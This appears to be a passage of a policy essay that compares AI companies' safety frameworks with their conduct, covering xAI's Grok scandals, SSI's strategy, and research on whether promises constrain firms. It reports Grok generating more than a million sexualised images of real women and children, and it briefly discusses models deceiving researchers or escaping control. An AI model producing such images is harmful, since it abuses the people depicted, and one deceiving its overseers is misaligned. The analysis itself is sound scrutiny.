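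xAI published its August framework on the same day. In it, the company said its models didn't show high levels of "concerning propensities" in real-world use. It meant tendencies such as deception and flattery, so the Hitler posts don't strictly contradict the claim. Still, xAI also presented Grok's public presence on X as a safety measure, because it lets the company see problems and respond quickly. In July that arrangement had meant that the public saw the problem first.

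The image scandal of early 2026 was worse. People used Grok to digitally undress real women and children, producing more than a million sexualised images, according to *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026). The blog VibeCodeHQ reported that Britain's privacy regulator opened investigations, India threatened to remove legal protections, and French prosecutors raided X's Paris offices. Grok's official account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and said it was urgently fixing them. According to a Reuters headline carried by DevStyler, xAI had reduced the deepfakes under regulatory pressure.

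xAI could have followed its December framework perfectly and still released the image tool. Its numerical limits covered dangerous questions about biology and chemistry and lying on a test, and its definition of catastrophe required mass casualties or enormous damage. Other companies' frameworks have much the same gap, since they also concentrate on catastrophes. They rely on ordinary product safety to prevent everything else, and at xAI that was missing or far too weak.

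Truth-seeking also didn't help with requests to undress people in photographs. Fortune reported that Musk has presented Grok's looser restrictions as part of what makes it truth-seeking. That makes some sense when a chatbot discusses unpopular opinions, but refusing to undress someone in a photograph withholds no truth, and the edited image would be false.

The costs continued after the merger. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly over these images, according to *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*. On 1 December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that New Mexico had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual images of real children. The state alleges that the companies ignored staff warnings.

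### "Everyone's job is safety"

A week after SpaceX bought xAI, Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led its research and safety work, announced that he was leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of the founding team had left by then. Ba thanked Musk and made no public complaint about safety, and Musk described some of the other departures as part of a reorganisation.

Former employees gave The Verge, a technology news site, a harsher account. One said in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026) that the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters, and called safety "a dead org at xAI". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported another's claim that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Both spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but the image scandal makes their claims easier to believe.

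Musk answered on X that xAI had no separate safety department "because everyone's job is safety". He called such departments fake, said they exist to reassure outsiders, and claimed that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets without a safety team. His objection to separate departments has some merit, because a safety team that can't stop a release may do little except write reassuring documents, and engineers who leave safety to another department can become careless.

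The comparison with his other companies is wrong, however. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. Companies also employ computer security specialists, even though they want everyone to think about security. Without specialists, an engineer who finds a serious problem may have nobody to take it to.

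In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI wasn't prioritising safety in Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026) reports that his concerns included discrimination and information about weapons of mass destruction. These are one side's claims, but if they are true, xAI punished an employee for raising safety concerns.

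Some safety work has continued. SpaceX introduced Grok 4.7 in September 2026 with new safeguards, and said the model had set records on two benchmarks for blocking malicious biology and cybersecurity requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). But xAI has fallen in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

Musk's reply also conflicts with xAI's own framework. Since August 2025, the company has said that it designates "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular risks. The first draft proposed one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This arrangement is sensible because somebody in particular has to be responsible for each risk.

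## Can Safe Superintelligence keep safety ahead by selling nothing?

SSI promises that its safety work will always stay ahead of its AI's capabilities. This is the boldest promise of the six companies, and SSI publishes the least evidence for it. Selling nothing helps, because SSI has no release deadlines to meet and no revenue to protect. But it still needs investors, computing power and researchers, and its competitors keep advancing. By early December 2026 SSI had apparently released no model, research paper or safety framework, so outsiders can't tell whether its safety work is ahead, or even whether it is a frontier developer.

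### The founding statement

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other directors briefly removed Altman as chief executive. He announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on 19 June, according to Hetzner's *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024). His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. In a statement of little more than 200 words, SSI said it would make its AI more capable "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

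The promise passes the ranking test, since safety comes first if the two conflict. But SSI named no trigger, and it didn't say how it measures safety or capability, how far ahead safety has to be, or what it would do if safety fell behind. Suppose its researchers found a way to make a model learn twice as fast, but their methods for checking the model's goals stopped working on the new version. Read literally, the promise requires SSI to wait until the checks work again. But an employee who argued for waiting would have no threshold to cite, and a manager who wanted to continue could reply that safety was still ahead overall.

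SSI also fails the cost test, though less obviously. It gives up the money it could earn from products, but it does so however its safety work is going. It never said it would accept a delay for safety's sake, and "as fast as possible" suggests the opposite. SSI also mentioned no outside evaluators, published tests or independent board. Hetzner noted that SSI didn't say whether it would cap its investors' returns, as OpenAI did at the time.

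### What SSI gains by having no products

When a company has a popular product, each extra week of testing can reduce sales or let a competitor launch first. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone before publishing a model card, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. SSI has no product to launch or customers to lose, so only its investors would be disappointed if it spent another month on safety or abandoned a promising model. Meta's history suggests that having nothing to sell matters, because Meta became more protective of its best model as it began to sell access.

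In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever called the market a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. He said other companies raise more money but use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and they need salespeople, engineers and researchers to work on product features. He argued that SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, therefore had a research budget closer to its competitors' than it looked. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that such companies divide their computing power among many more projects.

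A company that launches no products may also get more reliable results from its own tests. Sutskever suspects that developers inadvertently train their models for the public tests they want to do well on at release. That could explain why a model gets excellent scores but, in ordinary programming, fixes one bug by bringing back another. SSI has less reason to train for those tests because it has no release to prepare for.

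But SSI's insulation from commercial pressure mostly affects release, and a model can be dangerous before then. It could be stolen, or it could deceive the researchers using it. Having no revenue also exempts SSI from one of the few outside rules, California's SB 53 requirement to publish a safety framework, which applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### The pressures that remain

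SSI claimed to be insulated only from "short-term commercial pressures", and its investors will still want a return. In *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch counts three funding rounds totaling about $8 billion.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel |
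| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks led; Alphabet and Nvidia invested around the same time |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, reportedly | Unknown | Nvidia |

The valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months although SSI had no revenue, as Nolan (2025) noted while it was still raising the money. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said that the answer "will reveal itself". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) mentioned estimates that several investors were pressing him to show progress towards a product, but it named no source, so the evidence is weak. One investor, Gavin Baker, told a podcast audience when SSI's first model would come out, which was unhelpful to a company that wanted to "scale in peace".

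SSI also depends on the companies that supply its computing power. Before Nvidia invested in 2026, it mainly used Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google's cloud division announced the sale of those chips in April 2025, the same week that news came out that its parent company, Alphabet, was investing in SSI (Reuters, *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, 2025). SSI was therefore relying on Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, one of SSI's main competitors.

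Adding Nvidia as an investor makes SSI less dependent on Google, but Nvidia earns more when its customers train bigger models. According to Globes, Nvidia would probably get its investment back through SSI's chip purchases. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) also covered the SSI investment, and Nvidia has a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines, another young AI laboratory. If SSI paused for a year, Nvidia could lose chip sales and wait longer for a return on its investment. Nvidia therefore has an interest in SSI training large models soon, though there is no public sign that it has asked SSI to hurry.

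Keeping staff is another problem, because SSI has only about 50 employees and richer companies want them. Meta tried to buy the whole company in 2025. Sutskever told Patel that he refused, "but my former cofounder in some sense said yes". Gross, then chief executive, formally left on 29 June 2025 and went to Meta. CTech reported that Meta also hired his investment partner, Nat Friedman. Sutskever announced in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) that he was taking over as chief executive, with Levy as president.

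He told Patel that the move had given Gross "a lot of near-term liquidity", meaning money Gross could use now, whereas shares in SSI may take years to pay off. He also said nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. His refusal to sell is probably the best public evidence that he meant what he wrote about staying out of the market, since a sale would have made SSI part of a company with billions of users.

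SSI has the least control over its competitors' progress. If someone else builds a superintelligence first, SSI's caution may not matter much. Sutskever expected other companies' methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and he guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. A year later, those methods showed little sign of petering out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, though he added that they might not.

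SSI has a reason to hurry if superintelligence is close, but slow progress would give it a reason to start selling. Sutskever said that long timelines were a practical reason to reconsider the straight shot, presumably because investors won't fund research indefinitely.

### Two ways to find out whether an AI is safe

Straight-shot development means working towards superintelligence without releasing products on the way, whereas OpenAI's iterative deployment relies on learning from each release. The disagreement is partly about business and partly about what kind of evidence can show that an AI is safe.

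Patel argued for iterative deployment by comparing AI with aircraft and the Linux operating system. He couldn't think of another field in which engineers had made something safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Planes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them.

Developers also find rare problems sooner when they have many users. Suppose an assistant fails badly once in every million conversations. Fifty employees who each have 100 conversations with it a day would see the failure about once every 200 days, while a product with a million conversations a day would produce it about once a day. SSI could run millions of automated tests instead, but its staff would have to think of the right situations to test.

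Sutskever added his own argument for release, that people can't properly imagine powerful AI from reading about it and have to see it work. He predicted that once AI became visibly powerful, governments and the public would demand action and AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety.

One argument for a straight shot is that it avoids the rat race. Another is that a release can speed up competitors, which a developer avoids by keeping quiet. Sutskever pointed out that when one company produces a new kind of AI, others may not be able to tell how it works, but they learn that it is possible and start looking for the method.

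Lessons a developer learns from weak models may also not apply to strong ones. Users can report wrong answers but not hidden goals, and an AI too weak to escape human control gives little evidence of what a stronger one would do if it could escape. The aircraft comparison is limited here too, because engineers survived to learn from each crash, while a strong AI's failure might leave no one alive to investigate it.

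Much of this depends on whether evidence about one model applies to the next. If it does, iterative deployment looks better, because the developer finds most problems while they are still small. If it doesn't, neither users' experience with weaker models nor SSI's private tests of its own weaker models prove much about a superintelligence. A straight shot would then spare SSI the pressure of commercial competition, but SSI still wouldn't know whether the final system was safe. The only people checking it would be a few dozen employees whose careers depend on the project.

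### How Sutskever changed his position

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates Patel's interview to 25 November 2025. FutureSearch dates it to July 2026 and treats it as a recent hint that SSI might release something. But Sutskever spoke eight months before the Nvidia deal, so his remarks are weaker evidence of what SSI planned after it.

Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight for superintelligence, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." His reasons for doubt were that timelines might be long and that he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. Even in a straight shot, he said, "you would still do a gradual release of it", and the only question was what to release first. He had come to "place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", and said this might change the company's plans.

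This brings the two strategies closer, since both would now involve gradual release. They still differ over how capable the first released system should be. Under SSI's plan, the company would start learning from users when its AI was already extremely capable and mistakes could do the most damage.

Sutskever also described the eventual product as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that doesn't know much yet and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one. It wouldn't be able to do every job at first, and deployment would involve a period of trial and error. But then SSI couldn't complete its safety work before release, because tests on the student would only partly show how it would behave as a doctor. Patel raised the possibility that if many copies learned different jobs and pooled their knowledge, the combined system could become superintelligent without anyone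 redesigning it. SSI would have to keep safety ahead of an AI that changed every day, and its founding statement doesn't explain how.

His ideas about alignment make it hard to define what keeping safety "ahead" would mean, even before release. He thinks the basic weakness of current models is that they are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He suggested that their unreliable grasp of human values might be an example of this. If so, a single discovery could make AI both safer and far more capable, and SSI would have no separate safety work to put ahead of its work on capabilities.

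The discovery also wouldn't settle what the AI should care about. Sutskever liked the idea of an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought it might be easier to build than one that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. Patel objected that AIs would eventually make up most sentient beings, so this goal might be a poor choice for anyone who wanted people to stay in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but wasn't sure how.

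When Patel asked how SSI's plan for making superintelligence go well differed from other companies' plans, Sutskever named its technical approach. He didn't repeat the promise to keep safety ahead, and he expected the companies' alignment strategies to converge eventually.

### Ten times the computing power

In July 2025 Sutskever told his staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." On 27 July 2026 SSI announced that an investment from Nvidia would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months". It wrote that it had reached the point "where our research is worth scaling", as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. SSI could have had enough compute in 2025 and still want more in 2026, because testing an idea takes less computing power than building the best possible system with it. Seetharaman reported for Reuters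 that Nvidia was investing $5 billion and that the deal had come together within weeks.

This would have been a good time to show that safety was ahead. Ten times the computing power could make SSI's models much more capable, and a company following the 2024 statement would first check that its safety work was ready. SSI may well have done so, but in their joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) and SSI wrote only that the research aimed at a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. They mentioned no safety test that SSI had passed and no result that would make it stop. Eight months after Sutskever's "Maybe", they also still called SSI a "straight-shot" lab.

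Rumours of a launch followed almost immediately. Baker said in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Later in August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to what would be the year's most important new model. He didn't name the developer, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that people soon guessed it was SSI because his firm had invested in it. Globes described a model that could update its own weights while reading a document, and reported that experts believed SSI had overcome the loss of safety restraints seen in earlier attempts, though none of them had published any evidence for this.

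SSI has not launched anything. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) found no notable models or papers in July, and none seem to have appeared since. In August, FutureSearch estimated a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and by autumn it had cut that to 8%.

### What outsiders can conclude from the silence

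SSI might be far ahead on safety and waiting for the right moment to release something, its research might have failed, or it might even have a dangerous system that it can barely control. Outsiders would see no model and no papers in any of these cases, so SSI's silence gives them almost no reason to prefer one explanation to another. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will publish nothing before the end of 2028, and thinks it could eventually reach the frontier without showing the public anything on the way.

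SSI has apparently kept its promise not to sell products for two and a half years. It hasn't exposed the public to an unsafe model, and it has given its competitors little to copy. But its record would look the same if it had never built a model worth releasing, so this isn't much evidence of restraint.

Competition gives SSI a good reason to keep its research secret, but little reason to withhold a safety framework. The company could explain which abilities would make it stop training, how it protects its models from theft and who can halt a training run, without revealing how the models learn. It could also give outside evaluators confidential access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. SSI gave Nvidia "rare access" to its research before Nvidia invested, according to their joint announcement, but Nvidia had a commercial interest as a prospective investor and a chip seller.

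## Why would a company's stated position predict its conduct at all?

A stated position can predict a company's conduct for two reasons. Companies that are already careful may be more likely to promise to be careful, which political scientists call screening. The promise may also make a company behave better than it otherwise would, which they call constraint. If neither happens, the statement is cheap talk, meaning that a company loses nothing by making it, even insincerely. Studies of treaties, chemical plants and large American companies suggest that promises alone are a poor guide to conduct, especially if nobody can punish those who break them.

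### When a promise is informative

Suppose AI companies are either careful or careless, in equal numbers, and outsiders can't tell which is which. Each can promise not to release a model until outside testers have approved its safeguards. A company that makes the promise gains 10 units from a better reputation, which brings easier hiring, friendlier regulators and more customers. A careful company loses only 4 units by keeping the promise, because it would have done most of the testing anyway, while a careless company loses 15. A company caught breaking the promise loses 30. Assume also that the careful company keeps its word even when nobody checks.

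| Choice | Nobody checks | 20% chance of getting caught | 50% chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company promises and keeps its word | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Careless company promises and keeps its word | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Careless company promises and breaks its word | 10 | 4 | −5 |
| Either company says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When nobody checks, both companies promise. An observer who hears the promise still has only a 50% chance of dealing with a careful company, so the promise doesn't help identify which company is careful. Observers might realize this and cut the reward to 5, but both companies would still gain by promising.

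With a 20% chance of getting caught, the careless company expects to lose 6 of its 10 units, so it still gains by promising. Once the chance rises above one in three, it expects to lose more than it gains by lying, so it stays silent. Observers can then trust the promise because it is a costly signal, one that is too expensive for a company that doesn't mean it.

Even a very demanding promise is uninformative if nobody can find out whether the company keeps it. A promise that is too vague to break, such as a promise to build AI responsibly, is uninformative for the same reason.

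In 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business group, that companies should serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argued that signing is riskier on average for insincere executives, who are more likely to contradict the statement and be publicly shamed. Some insincere executives will sign anyway, so they called the signature an "informative, if fuzzy, signal".

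A promise can also constrain a company's conduct. Suppose keeping the promise cost the careless company 8 instead of 15. With a 50% chance of getting caught, it would lose 5 if it promised and cheated but gain 2 if it promised and kept its word. Both companies would then promise and behave carefully. Observers still couldn't tell the companies apart, but the promise would have improved the careless company's conduct.

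The cost of keeping a promise can also change after a company makes it. If a competitor catches up, that cost might rise from 4 to 12. The company already has the reputation, so it now compares 12 with the expected penalty for cheating. At a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 15, and the company has a financial reason to keep its word. At 20%, the expected penalty is only 6, and whether the company keeps its word depends on how much it really cares. An AI company can also rewrite the promise, which usually brings a smaller penalty than getting caught breaking it.

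### Do treaties change behaviour?

Countries mostly obey the treaties they sign, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether treaties constrain countries' behavior or screen for countries that would have complied anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) pointed out that high compliance is weak evidence of constraint, since countries often write treaties that require little more than they would have done without them.

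von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, explained the problem with a medical example. If sick people choose to take a new drug and healthy people don't, comparing the two groups afterwards won't show whether the drug works. Researchers solve this by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign countries to treaties.

Her case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for things such as foreign trade. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in about 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for measurable differences such as economic growth.

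But von Stein noticed that much of the improvement came before countries signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signature, partly because the Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. In a statistical model that also allowed for hidden differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that the treaty mainly screened out countries that weren't ready to comply.

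Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking it has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it won't sign, so the constraint itself produces screening. A government may also improve its behaviour in advance because it plans to sign, in which case the earlier improvement is partly due to the treaty.

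They also found technical faults in the model and attributed most of the disagreement to other choices, such as how each study handled the passage of time. They paired countries that had just signed with similar ones that hadn't, matching them on their recent restrictions, membership of the world trade system and other signs of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large, and matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the countries.

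The size of the effect remains uncertain, but neither side thinks that comparing signatories with everyone else is enough. The same problem applies to AI companies. If a safety promise only screens, it predicts good conduct while the company has the same leaders, finances and competitors as when it made the promise. If the promise constrains, it should still affect the company's conduct after those change. AI companies' promises probably constrain less than Article VIII, which a country can't formally withdraw from after accepting it.

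### Changing the policy without changing the practice

A company can also keep its promise on paper while carrying on as before. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the policies and departments outsiders expect, because looking legitimate brings support, and then keep them separate from the daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. An AI company might write a framework, appoint a safety committee and publish reports, while its engineers release models on the same dates with the same safeguards as before. This can happen without anyone lying, since the people who wrote the policy may believe it works.

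The American chemical industry gave researchers an unusually good chance to study whether a company's stated position predicts its conduct. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to join.

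Members assessed their own progress each year. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could therefore comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

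King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some models members improved more slowly, though that difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies.

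Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully reported great progress since joining, even though companies outside the programme had done at least as well.

The numerical example above assumed that both kinds of company gain equally from a good reputation. In the chemical industry, the dirtier companies probably had more to gain, because they were more likely to face lawsuits and protests. A promise without checks can then attract the dirtier companies. The programme does seem to have protected reputations, since Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began.

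Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using influences on membership that shouldn't directly affect a particular plant's pollution. In an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they gave the example of a company that joins because of local pressure on its New Jersey plant. Its Louisiana plant then becomes part of the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

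### Where self-regulation worked

The same two economists reached the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Another method gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66, which still pointed to a real benefit.

One likely reason the programme worked for accidents but failed for pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas pollution mostly harms other people and is harder to notice. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the industry's losses from accidents at $3–5 billion a year. Companies already wanted to avoid those losses and may have learned how from the programme. Inspection can't explain the different results for accidents and pollution, because the programme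 had no outside inspectors at the time.

Nuclear power is a better example of self-regulation that restrained companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox reported that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had relatively few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

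Inspection without that kind of threat has a weaker record. Responsible Care required certification by outside auditors from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant average effect on accidents either. Auditors may have mostly checked whether companies had the right management systems, which a company can have without polluting less. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King listed impartial evaluation as a feature of effective programmes, but also the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners.

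Like nuclear power, AI has only a few leading companies. But they compete fiercely, and no regulator with powers like those of nuclear regulators enforces their frameworks.

### The Business Roundtable's signatories

The Business Roundtable statement is closer to an AI company's mission statement than Responsible Care was, because it stated broad values and had no detailed code. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed companies that signed it with a control group weighted to match them in size, growth, profitability and other respects, using data from 2018, the year before the statement, and 2020, the year after.

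Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have been penalised for breaking a federal rule. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones, and it didn't narrow after they signed. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but the results held when the researchers used two years on each side of the signing.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal also looked at companies that signed later, after seeing the public reaction. The original signatories took a bigger risk, so if that risk deterred insincere companies, they should have been the more sincere group. But they had worse records than their peers, while the late signatories' records were no different from those of companies that never signed. The data included only 40 late signatories, so this is weak evidence. A simpler sign that the statement was empty is that almost none of the chief executives had asked their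 boards for approval before signing, which they would presumably have done if they had planned a major change.

Dammann and Lawrence studied the same statement and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They found that signatories scored better on their treatment of workers, communities and the environment, and were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. According to Raghunandan and Rajgopal, commercial scores of this kind mostly reflect how much a company discloses, so companies that publish many reports can score well while breaking the law more often. Penalties are better evidence because government agencies impose them. The Russian withdrawals can't be dismissed as disclosure, since leaving a country is costly conduct, but the difference was small. Anyone who scores AI companies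 by reading their safety documents also risks measuring disclosure rather than conduct.

### What AI companies should do if these accounts are right

Studies of chemical plants or treaties cannot settle how AI companies behave, but each explanation implies something different about those companies and could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
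| Cheap talk | Companies with strong and weak statements behave about equally well in ways that outsiders can check, such as publishing test results by release day | Companies with stronger statements reliably behave better |
| Screening | A company behaves well before it makes a promise and continues to after weakening it, unless its leaders or circumstances change | Its conduct changes soon after the wording does, with nothing else different |
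| Constraint | A company keeps a promise that has become expensive, and behaves worse once it drops the promise | Companies repeatedly rewrite or ignore promises that would delay them |
| Decoupling | Companies add frameworks, committees and reports, but their release dates and safeguards stay the same | Companies delay launches or strengthen safeguards because a framework requires it |
| Self-interest | Companies keep promises about dangers to themselves, such as theft of their models, better than promises about harm to the public | They keep both kinds equally well |
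| Outside enforcement | Companies publish safety documents more punctually since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, while promises that no law covers show no such improvement | Punctuality doesn't improve, or companies get equally better at keeping promises that no law covers |

Several of these explanations can be true of one company at once, and six companies are too few for the statistical methods researchers used on thousands of chemical plants. Individual decisions therefore matter more as evidence. If a company publishes a framework and then releases every model on schedule, its safeguards may have been ready each time, or it may never have let the framework delay anything. Outsiders can learn much more from a case in which the safeguards weren't ready and following the framework would have hurt the company.

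## Do companies with stronger statements score better?

Companies that publish demanding safety rules generally get better safety grades than companies that publish none. But the link is much weaker for the harm their products do than for how well they document their testing, and it doesn't help much in telling the leading companies apart. The best comparison covers only nine companies and excludes SSI, which made the boldest promise.

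### How the AI Safety Index works

The grades come from the Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June. Four of the companies are new to this comparison: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) from China, and Mistral from France. The index leaves out SSI because the institute concentrates on companies that have released highly capable models.

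The evidence consists of public documents, news reports, safety test results and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. The indicators fall into six domains. Reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
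|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
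| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk Assessment covers how companies test their main models for dangerous abilities and whether they let outsiders test them. Current Harms covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and how companies handled serious incidents. The other four domains depend more on what companies have written down or how they are organised.

### Putting numbers on the statements

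To compare these grades with the companies' statements, we can score the statements on the four tests. A company gets 2 points for each test it clearly passes, 1 for each it partly passes and 0 for each it fails. The scores are based on the texts in force on 3 June 2026, so they exclude Anthropic's July revision and xAI's June revision.

| Company | Ranking | Trigger | Cost | Outside check | Total |
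|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta's high total comes from its April 2026 framework, which requires the company to halt a sufficiently dangerous project whatever its competitors do, while Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on competitors. The institute's reviewers judged the same texts but preferred Anthropic's framework because it was the most detailed, and they thought Meta had weakened its commitment to pause.

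The four lowest-scoring companies have not published a framework. Z.ai and Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit but never produced it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a Chinese set of AI safety commitments, but signatories are meant to define their own "realistic safety risk baselines", and none of the three has published any.

### Calculating the correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they have no consistent relationship and −1 if one reverses the other. The first step is to rank the companies on each measure, giving tied companies the average of their places. OpenAI and Meta share first and second place for their statements, so each gets a rank of 1.5.

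The second step is to square the difference between each company's two ranks. The last two columns repeat this using only Risk Assessment and Current Harms, since publishing documents earns more credit in the other domains. For example, Anthropic's C+ and B- are worth 2.3 and 2.7 points, and their average of 2.5 ranks it first.

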